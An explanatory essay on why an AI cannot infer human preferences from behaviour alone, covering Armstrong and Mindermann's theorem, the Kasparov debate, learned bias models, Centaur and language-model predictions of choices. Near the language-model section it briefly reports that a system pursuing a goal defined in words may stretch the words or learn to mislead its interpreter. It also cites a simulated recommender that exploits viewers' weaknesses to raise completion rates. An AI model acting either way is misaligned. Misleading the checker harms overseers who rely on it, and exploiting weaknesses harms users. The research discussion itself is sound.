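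To learn anything about her preferences, the observer has to treat some planners as more likely than others, but her behaviour can't show which ones are. With a perfectly rational chooser, an experimenter can remove most of the remaining ambiguity by watching the person in other environments. That wouldn't help here, because the observer already knows what she would do in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann see the result as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's principle that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

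### Three explanations that always fit

Armstrong and Mindermann call three of the compatible pairs degenerate. Anyone can construct them from any policy without knowing anything else about the person.

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| She wants nothing and acts by rote | Zero for everything | Returns her policy, whatever the input |
| She wants exactly what she does | 1 for the action she takes in each situation, 0 for any other | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
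| She wants the opposite and always fails | −1 for the action she takes, 0 for any other | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

All three predict the woman's behaviour perfectly, but they are useless to an assistant. Suppose the forecast is dry, she is leaving home without her umbrella, and the assistant knows that the forecasters have missed a storm. If it knew that she wanted to stay dry, it would hand her the umbrella. An assistant that thinks she wants nothing has no reason to do so, and one that thinks she wants to do exactly what she does will let her go without it. One that thinks she always fails to get what she wants will hand her the umbrella today, but hide it the next time rain is forecast.

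Under each of these explanations, she either never makes a mistake or makes one every time she acts, so the assistant can't find the particular mistakes it could help with.

### How much a wrong guess can cost

The assistant has to act even if it can't tell what she wants, ideally with a cautious policy that does reasonably well under every reward function. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had already proved a limit on such policies for a related problem, in which an agent receives a reward signal that may be corrupted. For example, a household robot might get full reward for standing in the shower. Armstrong and Mindermann treat human behaviour as a similarly corrupted signal, a distorted version of the best policy, and apply the same limit to it.

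The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. Suppose the assistant makes ten decisions for the woman, each worth 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Reversing the reward function makes every right decision wrong and every wrong decision right, so an assistant that scores 7 under the original scores 3 under the reverse. Its regret, the shortfall from the best possible score of 10, is 3 under the original and 7 under the reverse. The two regrets always add up to 10, the maximum possible regret, so the larger is at least 5. Since the observations fit both reward functions equally well, no assistant can rule out a regret of at least half the maximum.

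An assistant that tosses a coin for each decision expects to score 5 under either reward function, which is the best guarantee available. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar theorem about the share of attainable value that an agent loses. In its example, the agent doesn't know which of two places is rewarding, so the best it can do is alternate between them and lose half the value.

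This limit describes the worst case, which may be very unlikely. If the assistant is 99% sure which reward function is right and acts on it, its expected regret is only 0.1 out of 10. The theorem implies only that this confidence can't have come from behaviour alone. Everitt and colleagues say their result isn't surprising, since an agent that allows for every possible corruption has assumed no connection between the signal and the truth. They take it as a reason to specify that connection.

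### Why simpler explanations are no better

Computer scientists call results like these no-free-lunch theorems. They usually stop mattering if the observer prefers simple explanations, a preference known as Occam's razor. For example, infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a straight line, but most people would extend the line. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that Occam's razor doesn't help infer what a person wants.

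Simplicity is measured here by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. The argument starts from the fact that the planner and the reward function together generate the policy.

1. Take the shortest program for any compatible pair and add an instruction to run the planner on the reward function. The result is a program for the policy. So the shortest program for the policy can't be much longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair.
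2. Each degenerate pair needs only the program for the policy and a few more lines. For the woman who wants exactly what she does, the extra lines compare each option with the policy, score a match as 1 and anything else as 0, and pick the highest score.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as short as any compatible pair can be.

A separate argument shows that simplicity can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. If a planner and a reward function fit the policy, they still fit after we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back. The woman's behaviour then fits wanting to get wet and choosing badly as well as it fits wanting to stay dry and choosing well. The reversed description needs only a few more symbols. Engineers often write programs that pick the option with the lowest cost, and if we call the numbers rewards instead of costs,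 the same program describes a person who always picks the option with the lowest reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the rote explanation, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complicated would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not a mixture of them. For example, the woman could act by rote in half of all situations and, in the other half, want exactly what she does.

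### Where the argument stops being a proof

The argument about simplicity depends on the programming language. A language could be designed in which the character "0" stands for the true planner and reward function, which would make them the shortest explanation. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which converting one planner-reward pair into another adds at most a small number of symbols. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and how small the number must be is a matter of intuition.

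Two explanations of about the same length can still differ greatly in probability. The standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit in its program, so an explanation that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. But whether the explanation that the woman wants to stay dry is the shorter or the longer one may depend on something like whether the programming language has a built-in command for "highest" or for "lowest". The observer would then be very confident about her preferences because of a feature of the language that has nothing to do with her.

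The other gap is larger. To show that Occam's razor would positively favour the degenerate explanations, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the true explanation to be longer than they are. They only conjecture that it is, and give three reasons. The first is that human error is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and this effect, known as anchoring, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner has to give the size of every such effect. The second is that people disagree about what is rational, both between cultures and within them, so describing the policy would not be enough to determine which account is right. The third is that philosophers and economists have spent a very long time looking for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences without finding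 one.

These reasons may prove too much, because similar ones apply to physics, where few people would conclude that simplicity is useless. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe by an empty beginning and a law that lists everything that ever happens. This explanation needn't be much longer than the shortest one, since it could use the real laws to generate its list. The real laws are also complicated, and physicists haven't finished finding them.

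The comparison shows that, however complex human wants and errors are, the rote explanation is simpler only if there is a shorter way to describe what people do that leaves wants and errors out. If there isn't, the rote explanation has to contain the true one inside its copy of the policy, and will be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann could answer that the true explanation contains more information than the policy, because it also specifies how far each action falls short. But an explanation with more information can still be the shortest way to generate the policy, as the laws of physics may be for the history of the universe. I think the conjecture is still open. The argument about reversed preferences doesn't depend on it, and is enough to show that simplicity is an unreliable guide to what people want.

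### Was Kasparov trying to lose?

Russell accepts that people aren't rational but doesn't think the theorem has much practical importance. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he described an imaginary version of the chess champion Garry Kasparov who wants to lose every game but whose decision-making is reversed, so he keeps playing the best move he can find. Winning makes him miserable, but his attempts to show it are reversed too, so he smiles and shakes his fists in triumph. Russell agrees that this is logically possible and connects it with what the philosopher Donald Davidson called radical interpretation.

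Russell objects that it takes away the meaning of the word "preference". If a player resigns every time he could give checkmate in one move, it makes no sense to insist that he wants to win. Russell proposes instead to assume that people are minimally rational, meaning that they generally make the obvious choice when there is one.

Minimal rationality rules out the reversed Kasparov, who would have to get the easiest choices wrong, but not the other two degenerate explanations. A Kasparov who wants exactly the moves he plays gets every obvious choice right, because whatever he plays is the best option by definition. A Kasparov who wants nothing never faces an obvious choice. To exclude these two, the observer must also assume that people want something and sometimes fail to get it.

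We also can't tell where people go wrong in hard cases just by knowing that they choose well in easy ones. Everitt and colleagues found a similar difficulty when they let the agent assume that some states were free of corruption. They constructed problems in which at most two of the remaining states are corrupted, but the agent can't tell which. With 100 of these remaining states, its average regret can approach 0.99 per step in the long run, where the best reward is 1. Human error is a different kind of corruption, so this isn't a direct objection to Russell, but it suggests that drawing conclusions about hard cases from easy ones requires additional assumptions.

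Armstrong (2023) reports another version of Russell's objection in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*. In 1997, Kasparov won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue. It would be ridiculous to suppose that he was trying to lose and won by accident.

Armstrong agrees about Kasparov, but he has also played chess against his young daughter. In some of those games he played badly on purpose to encourage her, trying to lose without making it too obvious. Sometimes he won anyway, because he couldn't get her to see the trick he had left open for her.

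Russell's example shows that observers can be entirely justified in ruling out a strange explanation that fits all the moves. Armstrong's example shows that their knowledge of the context justifies them. Kasparov was playing in public with $700,000 at stake. Real money and Monopoly money are both coloured paper, but we would expect something different if he played his own daughter for $700,000 in Monopoly money.

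The daughter example doesn't show on its own that unlimited observation would fail. Someone who saw Armstrong play other adults, and heard him tell a friend about the game afterwards, would soon work out what he had been doing. But they would be assuming that he tries to win against adults and tells his friends the truth, and the theorem applies to those assumptions too. Russell said on the podcast that he didn't think he and Armstrong radically disagreed, and he seems to be right. Both accept that the observer has to assume something. Russell thinks the necessary assumptions are so ordinary that we needn't worry about them, while Armstrong worries that a machine won't have them unless somebody supplies them.

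Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where a player's motive is harder to guess. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings over tens. Of the 990 hands Bob could hold, only a pair of tens would beat her, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Both explanations make her call rational given her beliefs about Bob's hand, but they give her exactly opposite preferences.

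If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The theorem doesn't exclude this evidence, because it comes from outside her policy. With a human Alice, we would have to work out which brain activity represents the cards. Researchers have started to do something like this for AI agents, whose internal workings are easier to examine. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judges an agent's actions against both its actual surroundings and its internal picture of them. It also cites a 2025 proof that differences between an agent's model of the world and the world itself strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals from its behaviour.

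### Perfect prediction is not enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion in 2015 without a theorem. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, computing power is unlimited and we have a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, and very hard even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy world.

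In most of machine learning, a more accurate model is better, but even a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows an AI to imitate them. To do better than the person, the AI needs to know which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to correct, so Christiano describes the model of the person's errors as "the main affair". Ordinary training can't produce this model of errors, because two models that predict the same behaviour are equally accurate, even if one classifies as mistakes everything that the other classifies as preferences.

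Christiano also doubts that human behaviour always has a fixed goal behind it. Our decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped. If the brain is optimising anything in a principled sense, he thinks it is probably reproductive success, which few people would want an assistant to pursue on their behalf. Progress in cognitive science might show that the question of what the brain is optimising was not well defined.

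Christiano argues that the problem is hard but, unlike the theorem, leaves open the possibility of a solution. He also thinks that inferring goals already works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Designing a city isn't such a domain.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulate how predicting what people will do differs from serving them. Their system chooses one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. The user is more likely to finish a video that matches their tastes, or one whose tricks, such as cliffhangers, match their weaknesses. When the system had information on both and chose the video the user was most likely to finish, users finished about 77% of the videos but ended up about 2.4 points worse off than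 if they had done something else. When it chose the video they would most enjoy, users finished only 46% but ended up about 3 points better off.

In this simulation, tastes and weaknesses affect the chance of finishing a video in exactly the same way. Gorman and Armstrong decided which five of the ten numbers describing a user were preferences. Someone who saw only what the users watched could learn all ten numbers but not tell which five those were.

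Asking people what they want does not settle the question on its own, because an answer is another piece of behaviour and the theorem covers it as well. Christiano's table would already include the person's answer to "Was that a mistake?" for every action they might take. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgments of their own values can depend on the order in which an interviewer asks the questions. It is still sensible to assume that people are right about their mistakes, but observation alone cannot establish it.

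### Which assumptions could fill the gap?

Observation alone can't supply the missing assumptions about what someone wants or what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Every method that infers preferences from choices relies on some. Noisy rationality, for example, assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones. In the printer example, the observer assumed that the label in the second shop changed what the family noticed, not what they wanted. An observer who assumed that the label had made them care about running costs for the first time would have reached a different conclusion from the same two purchases.

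Gorman and Armstrong describe several kinds of assumption. Some are part of how we ordinarily understand one another, such as the assumption that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others are about how to resolve conflicts between a person's preferences, for example, that moral values matter more than tastes, or that the AI should disregard a person's unconscious prejudices if the person would want that. There must also be assumptions about how to extend preferences to situations that nobody has met before.

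Gorman and Armstrong compare normative assumptions to the labels in machine learning, because an AI can't learn human values from unlabelled data alone. They think writing out all these assumptions by hand would be prohibitively complex, partly because people aren't aware of many of the ones they make. For example, a programmer who corrects an "obvious error" in a dataset may have added one without noticing.

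People often agree about one another's motives, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share many of these assumptions. But a 1984 study they cite found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. An AI that learned its assumptions from one group could misjudge members of the other, and watching them for longer wouldn't correct the error.

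Later formal work shows how much the observer's conclusions depend on the assumption chosen. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who is still learning what to do. One version assumes only that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning their average shortfall from the best fixed way of acting shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find out which action the person prefers in each state but, in general, nothing else. If a diner learns to order curry every time, the observer never finds out whether she prefers steak to fish.

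If we instead assume that the person is noisily rational, the observer can recover the reward function itself, with an error that depends on how often the person visits each state. The diner would now occasionally order steak and fish, and how often she ordered each would show how much she liked it. But the paper points out that this model isn't a realistic account of limited thinking, because a person who followed it perfectly would need to know the exact value of every option, including the ones they choose by mistake.

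### Can language models supply the assumptions?

If the list is too long to write, an AI might get it from the enormous amount that people have written about one another. Armstrong tested this on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. He told it that Kasparov had played a weak queen move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. The model answered that he definitely did. When Armstrong changed the opponent to Kasparov's young daughter, it answered that Kasparov probably cared more about encouraging her than about winning.

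The test was easy and is now of historical interest. The second prompt mentioned that Kasparov was trying to encourage his daughter to play, so the model only had to repeat a motive that Armstrong had supplied. A reader who repeated the test got the same results from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, but the original version gave a huge range of answers that were useless for this purpose. Training on human text alone was apparently not enough for the model to give sensible answers reliably. The feedback helped, so some of the normative assumptions may have come from the people who gave it and from OpenAI's instructions to them.

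In more recent tests, models must infer goals that the prompt doesn't reveal. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines a language model with inverse planning, which psychologists use to explain how people infer goals. The researchers tested this method on 300 scenarios in which someone searches an apartment for an object. It was more accurate overall than the other text-based methods they tried, including GPT-4 on its own, and its advantage was clearest on questions where the person's beliefs had changed during the search.

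*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model a few observed actions and a list of possible goals, without any examples to learn from. In one problem, an agent puts block A on block S, then block C on block A. The model correctly picked the goal that includes a tower with C on A and A on S. In another, where the actions didn't favour any one goal, it gave every goal the same likelihood.

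These models clearly rely on some normative assumptions. Nothing in the blocks problem shows that the agent is trying to build what it builds, and a model that gave the degenerate explanations serious weight couldn't have chosen between the goals. But someone stacking blocks or looking for an object in an apartment is fairly competent, so assuming minimal rationality is mostly enough to infer their goal. The tests provide less evidence about cases like Lee's or Alice's, where the person makes mistakes or hides their motive.

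Preferences are harder to infer when people depart from the textbook model of choice. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) tested whether a language model could learn from someone's past choices and give suitable advice on new budget problems. The paper used a theory of disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to outcomes worse than they expected. The language model learned the preferences reliably in some regions of the test and persistently failed in others.

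Language models may also have learned the wrong assumptions. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that language models treat people as highly rational decision-makers. The finding is about older models, and newer ones may do better, but a model that makes this assumption would probably misread Lee's losing move.

Armstrong also argued that a language model works with descriptions, so it may write sensibly about "human flourishing" without connecting the words to the same things in the world as we do. Several readers of his post thought that more capable models would overcome this. Even if they do, a system that pursues a goal defined in words may have an incentive to stretch the meaning of those words, because a looser definition of flourishing is easier to satisfy. One reply was that this can happen only if the system also controls the one that interprets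 the goal. Armstrong pointed out that separating the two wouldn't be enough, because the system pursuing the goal could still learn to mislead the interpreter.

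## Can an AI learn how people err instead of being told?

An observer has to assume something about how people choose, but it may not need to be told which mistakes they make. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to use data to learn the planner, which maps wants to behaviour. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer that assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. If the observer assumes the wrong bias, such as hyperbolic discounting, it might decide that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student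 could write it again.

Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, so that someone who exaggerates the danger of one icy path also exaggerates the danger of the next. This isn't enough to identify the planner, because a person who consistently pursued the opposite of what they wanted would satisfy it too. They therefore add one of two further assumptions:

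- The person is close to optimal.
- The observer knows what the person wanted on some of the tasks. A driving instructor who has told a pupil to go to the station, for example, can learn from the pupil's wrong turns how the pupil errs.

The learned planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. A program can fit that policy to the person's behaviour by adjusting either the network or the rewards while holding the other fixed. When the observer knows the rewards for 7,000 tasks, the program trains the network on those tasks, then uses it to infer the rewards on 1,000 others. When the observer knows no rewards, the program first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner on simulated tasks. It then makes an initial estimate of the person's rewards and adjusts the network and the estimate together.

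### What the learned planner gained

Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties and a move could slip sideways. One person planned perfectly. The others were a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two planners who were overconfident and underconfident, respectively, that moves would go as intended. Each also had a noisy version that was more likely to choose moves that looked better.

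The researchers scored each method by planning the best route for the rewards it had inferred, then measuring the true reward that route collected as a share of the maximum. The table averages their results over the six people without noise and the six with it.

| Planner used to infer the rewards | People without noise | People with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
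| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned network, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned network, person assumed near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact program that models a perfect planner | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming either standard model. Assuming that people plan perfectly worked surprisingly well when they were biased but their behaviour had no noise. Shah and colleagues suggest this was because these people usually reached the best square in the end, which showed the observer where it was.

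Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the loss from using an approximate network is much larger than the gain from learning. They base this on the perfect planner, where the exact program scored 98% and the learned networks about 87%. But the exact program's assumption was true of that person. When the same person made noisy choices, the program's score fell to 9%, while the learned networks scored about 91%. So the learned networks did worse when the fixed assumption was right or nearly right, and much better when it was badly wrong.

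The assumption that people are near optimal was essential when the observer knew no rewards. Without the initial training on a perfect planner, the network and rewards were adjusted together, and acting on the resulting rewards earned only 3% of the maximum. Yet on new maps with the same rewards but different walls, this version predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version with the initial training and 26% for the exact program. Several moves are often equally good, so even a method with the right rewards can predict the wrong one. A method can therefore predict people better than its rivals and still be almost useless for finding out what they want.

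### People who are still finding out what they like

The simulated people in these grids knew what they wanted from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies someone who has to find out by trying options. In each round, the person asks for an option, and the assistant provides either that option or another. The person then experiences how good the provided option is, but the assistant sees only the requests.

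Suppose a canteen serves a soup that is always decent and a curry that is usually excellent. A new employee's first curry is burnt, so she asks for soup from then on. An assistant that treats her as a noisy expert will bring whatever she requests most, and she will never discover that the curry is better. An assistant that knows she is learning would bring her the curry several more times, then settle on whatever she asks for afterwards.

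Chan and colleagues simulated 50 rounds with four options, each of which gave a reward of 0 or 1. One simulated person usually chose the option with the best average so far. An assistant with the right model of this person raised the total reward by 2.1, while one that assumed the person was a noisy expert lowered it by 4.0. The people who learn best alone are not always the easiest to help. Another simulated person repeated a choice after a reward and switched after a failure. This strategy works poorly alone, because a single failure makes the person abandon even the best option, but an assistant can infer from each choice whether the previous one was rewarded. With help, this person's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided strategy in the test.

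### What an observer can learn from a learner

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Gould and Russell consider an observer who can only watch. In their introductory example, a viewer explores a range of film genres before deciding she likes thrillers most, while a recommendation system tries to infer her tastes. The paper contains proofs and conjectures but no experiments.

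Regret has an exact meaning here. After the viewer has watched T films,

regret = T × (value of her best genre) − (total value of what she watched)

She is a no-regret learner if this total grows more slowly than T, so that her average loss per film shrinks towards zero. Suppose thrillers are worth 1 to her, comedies 0.6 and documentaries 0.2. If she watches 80 thrillers, 10 comedies and 10 documentaries, her regret is 100 − 88 = 12, or 0.12 per film. If her regret is 120 after 10,000 films, her average loss has fallen to 0.012 per film.

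An observer can find good films for her by guessing that her favourite genre is the one she watched last. The observer has no evidence for the first guess, so the loss from it is at most 1 if values run from 0 to 1. Each later guess repeats her previous choice, so it adds the same loss as that choice did for her. The observer's total loss is therefore at most her regret plus 1. If she wants different films when she is alone and when she is with her children, the observer copies her last choice in the same situation, and the limit becomes her regret plus the number of situations. Copying also repeats her mistakes, so one bad documentary leads to a recommendation for another, but such mistakes affect the average less and less.

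This rule reveals almost nothing about how much she likes each genre. Suppose she starts with a thriller and never watches anything else. She has no regret if she values thrillers at 1 and everything else at 0, or if she values every genre at 1. Whatever value the observer assigns to documentaries will be wrong by at least half a unit in one of these cases, even after she has watched a million thrillers. The difference matters if the service loses its licence to show thrillers and has to recommend something else. A viewer who explored more would provide better evidence, but the definition of a no-regret learner doesn't require her to explore.

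### Why a noisier learner reveals more

The paper's second kind of learner chooses using the noisy-rationality formula and her current estimate of each option's value. Her estimates approach the true values, but β stays fixed, so she keeps choosing every option some of the time.

Suppose β is 1 and, once she knows her tastes, she watches thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and documentaries 10%. The natural logarithm of 70/20 is 1.25, so she values thrillers 1.25 units more than comedies. If she watched ten films of each genre before she knew her tastes, those early choices distort the estimate, but less so as she watches more films. On average, the observer would see 59 thrillers and 24 comedies among her first 100 films, which gives an estimate of 0.90. Among her first 1,000, the observer would see 689 thrillers and 204 comedies, which gives 1.22.

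The paper proves that this averaging works in general, up to an added constant, if the observer knows β. The guarantee holds only once she has tried every option, which could take a long time with a large catalogue. It is also weaker when she chooses some option very rarely, because the observer then has little evidence of that option's value.

She reveals more because she keeps choosing films she likes less. In this example, she loses about 0.45 units per film forever, so she is not a no-regret learner. If she learned to choose only her favourites, she would be better off but would reveal less about the rest of her tastes.

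The table shows what the paper has established, both for a single repeated choice and for choices in many situations.

| What the observer wants to do | No-regret learner | Learner who becomes noisily rational |
|---|---|---|
| Find options nearly as good as her best | Proven | Conjectured |
| Match the choice probabilities that her true values imply | Impossible to guarantee | Conjectured |
| Estimate how much she values each option | Impossible to guarantee | Proven |

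The two conjectures, one for a single repeated choice and one for many situations, are that the total error in the choice probabilities grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices. A proof would also guarantee that the observer could find nearly best options. The proven result on values already provides part of this guarantee, since small errors in the values can cause only small losses when the observer picks the option that seems best. The conjectured limits would be stronger because they don't get worse when she chooses some options very rarely.

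### Learning from millions of human decisions

A network might learn how people behave from a large enough record of their decisions, without anyone writing down a formula. Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues did this for chess with Maia (2020), a program trained on games people had played online. Most chess programs look for the best move, but Maia predicts the move a player of a given strength would make, including mistakes.

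Almost everyone who plays chess wants to win, so researchers know the reward function and can compare Maia's predictions with the best moves to see how players of a given strength err. If Maia learned from a father's games against his young daughter, it might predict his losing moves very well, but the predictions wouldn't show whether he made them on purpose.

Centaur is a much broader model. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on a collection called Psych-101. The collection contains 160 psychological experiments transcribed into ordinary language, covering about 60,000 people and more than 10 million choices. The fine-tuning kept the original parameters fixed and added new ones amounting to 0.15% of the model's size.

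The main test used the tenth of participants left out of the training data. Centaur's score corresponds to giving a typical response a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists designed for the particular tasks. Centaur outperformed those specialised models in all but one experiment.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. Psych-101 contained a task about spaceships searching planets for treasure, and Centaur still predicted people's choices well when the story was about magic carpets. It also predicted choices among three options when the closest training experiments had two, and it predicted people's responses in logical reasoning better than the original Llama did, although the researchers had deliberately left that subject out of the training data.

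Critics doubt that these results show an understanding of how people think. *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that Psych-101 is valuable but denies that the model amounts to a theory. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* suggests that the model may predict responses without using the task as a person would. In the main test, Centaur could see a participant's earlier responses, and someone who has pressed the left button nine times may well press it again, whatever the task. Binz and colleagues partly addressed this by running Centaur through three kinds of experiment in which it saw its own earlier responses instead of a participant's. In one, its average score was 54.1, close to the human average of 52.8.

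The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues ran their own tests and found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Binz and colleagues had reported that people took longer to respond when Centaur's predictions were less certain, but this correlation doesn't show that Centaur itself behaves like a person.

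*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that any evaluation of a fine-tuned model has to examine its training data. New tasks are a harder test for this reason. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), Centaur models performed near chance on a new task that required gathering evidence before a final choice. They did no better than comparable Llama models, and their strategy was far from the human one. Centaur may therefore predict behaviour well in experiments like those in Psych-101 but not reliably model human error elsewhere.

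Even perfect predictions from Centaur would not show what people want. Suppose the model correctly predicts that a woman will take $5 for certain over a 50% chance of $12. She may dislike risk, or she may have misjudged the odds. An assistant should respect a dislike of risk and correct a misjudgment, but Centaur is trained only to predict the choice. Separating the two explanations would require knowing what people wanted in some of the experiments, and assuming that they make similar errors in the situations where the assistant is meant to help.

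### How rational do language models take people to be?

General-purpose language models have also learned from a great deal of evidence about people, though much of it comes from edited text. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested what the models had learned by asking them to predict people's choices between gambles. A typical problem offers $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The researchers compared the models' predictions with people's actual choices on 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people.

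They also compared the predictions with the simple rule of taking the gamble with the higher expected value (the average payoff over many plays). The table shows the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Whose choices or predictions | Correlation with the expected-value rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
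| People | 0.48 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o's predictions matched the rule much more closely than Llama-3-70B's, but matched people's choices no better. When asked to predict monkeys' choices, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to what people had done. When it was asked to answer without step-by-step reasoning, its correlation with the rule fell to 0.28, but its correlation with people's choices also fell, to 0.48. GPT-4 Turbo's answers suggested that it sometimes ignored the probabilities.

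In this test, "rational" means choosing the option with the highest expected value. The woman who takes the certain $5 departs from that rule even if she understands the odds perfectly and just dislikes risk. The models predicted people's choices badly, but that doesn't show that every departure from the rule was a mistake.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the models to infer preferences from choices. Someone who picks one sweet over a bag of two others probably likes it more than someone who picks it over a single other sweet. If the options are electric shocks, choosing one over two is very weak evidence of liking it. The models compared 47 such choices in pairs, judging which was stronger evidence that the person preferred a particular item.

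With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking for sweets correlated at 0.95 with a model that assumes noisy rationality, and at 0.97 with the rankings people gave in an earlier study. For shocks, the correlation with people's rankings was 0.87. People's rankings for sweets correlated at 0.98 with the same noisy-rationality model. So people also interpret others' choices as roughly rational, even though their own choices between gambles often depart from expected value.

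This makes the error hard to notice. Someone checking an AI's interpretation of another person's choice may approve it because they share the AI's assumption. Human feedback could then train a model to match what people expect of one another instead of what people do. But the second experiment didn't include choices that were known to be mistakes, so it doesn't show how often the models would misread one.

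The tests used models from 2024, and the later evidence is indirect. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models consistently maximise expected gains in their own choices unless instructed otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models many experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. More advanced or larger models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but advanced large models often answered questions about beliefs rationally.

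Both studies measured the models' own choices, not their predictions of people's choices. In 2024 the two were closely related. GPT-4o's correlation with the expected-value rule was 0.90 when it simulated a participant and 0.94 when it predicted one. But a current model could maximise expected gains in its own choices and still predict correctly that people won't. To find out whether the error persists, researchers would have to give current models the same prediction test.

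## What happens when the assumed model of the person is wrong?

An employee can pay part of her salary into a pension each month, and she does so in 20% of months. An observer who assumes noisy rationality puts the log-odds of saving at ln(2/8), or −1.39, and concludes that she would rather spend the money. But suppose that in three quarters of the months she never thought about her pension, and that her company saves nothing for employees who don't ask. She then made a decision in only a quarter of the months, and must have chosen to save in 80% of those, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The log-odds are now ln(8/2), or +1.39, so the estimated preference is just as strong but has the opposite sign.

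Her record can't show how often she made a decision. Every row of this table predicts that she saves in 20% of months.

| Months without a decision | Saving chosen in real decisions | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 |
| 25% | 27% | −1.01 |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 80% | +1.39 |

A longer record makes the problem worse because both observers become more confident, and at least one of them is wrong. If she saves in 20 months out of 100, the first observer's 95% interval runs from −1.9 to −0.9, which seems to rule out that she wants to save. An observer who knows that she made a decision in only a quarter of the months would conclude from the same interval that she chose saving in at least 53% of her decisions.

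Changing the company's rule would distinguish the two explanations. If the company saved for everyone who didn't object, an employee who always decides and dislikes saving would still save in 20% of months. The inattentive employee would save in 95% of months, 75% by default and 20% by choice.

### What employees do when the default changes

Many American employers have switched to enrolling employees automatically in 401(k) plans, which are workplace retirement savings accounts. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, found that participation was significantly higher under automatic enrollment. Among new employees it more than doubled, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*. Many of them also kept the contribution rate and investment fund their employer had picked, although few employees hired earlier had chosen that combination. This often meant missing part of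 the money the employer would have added.

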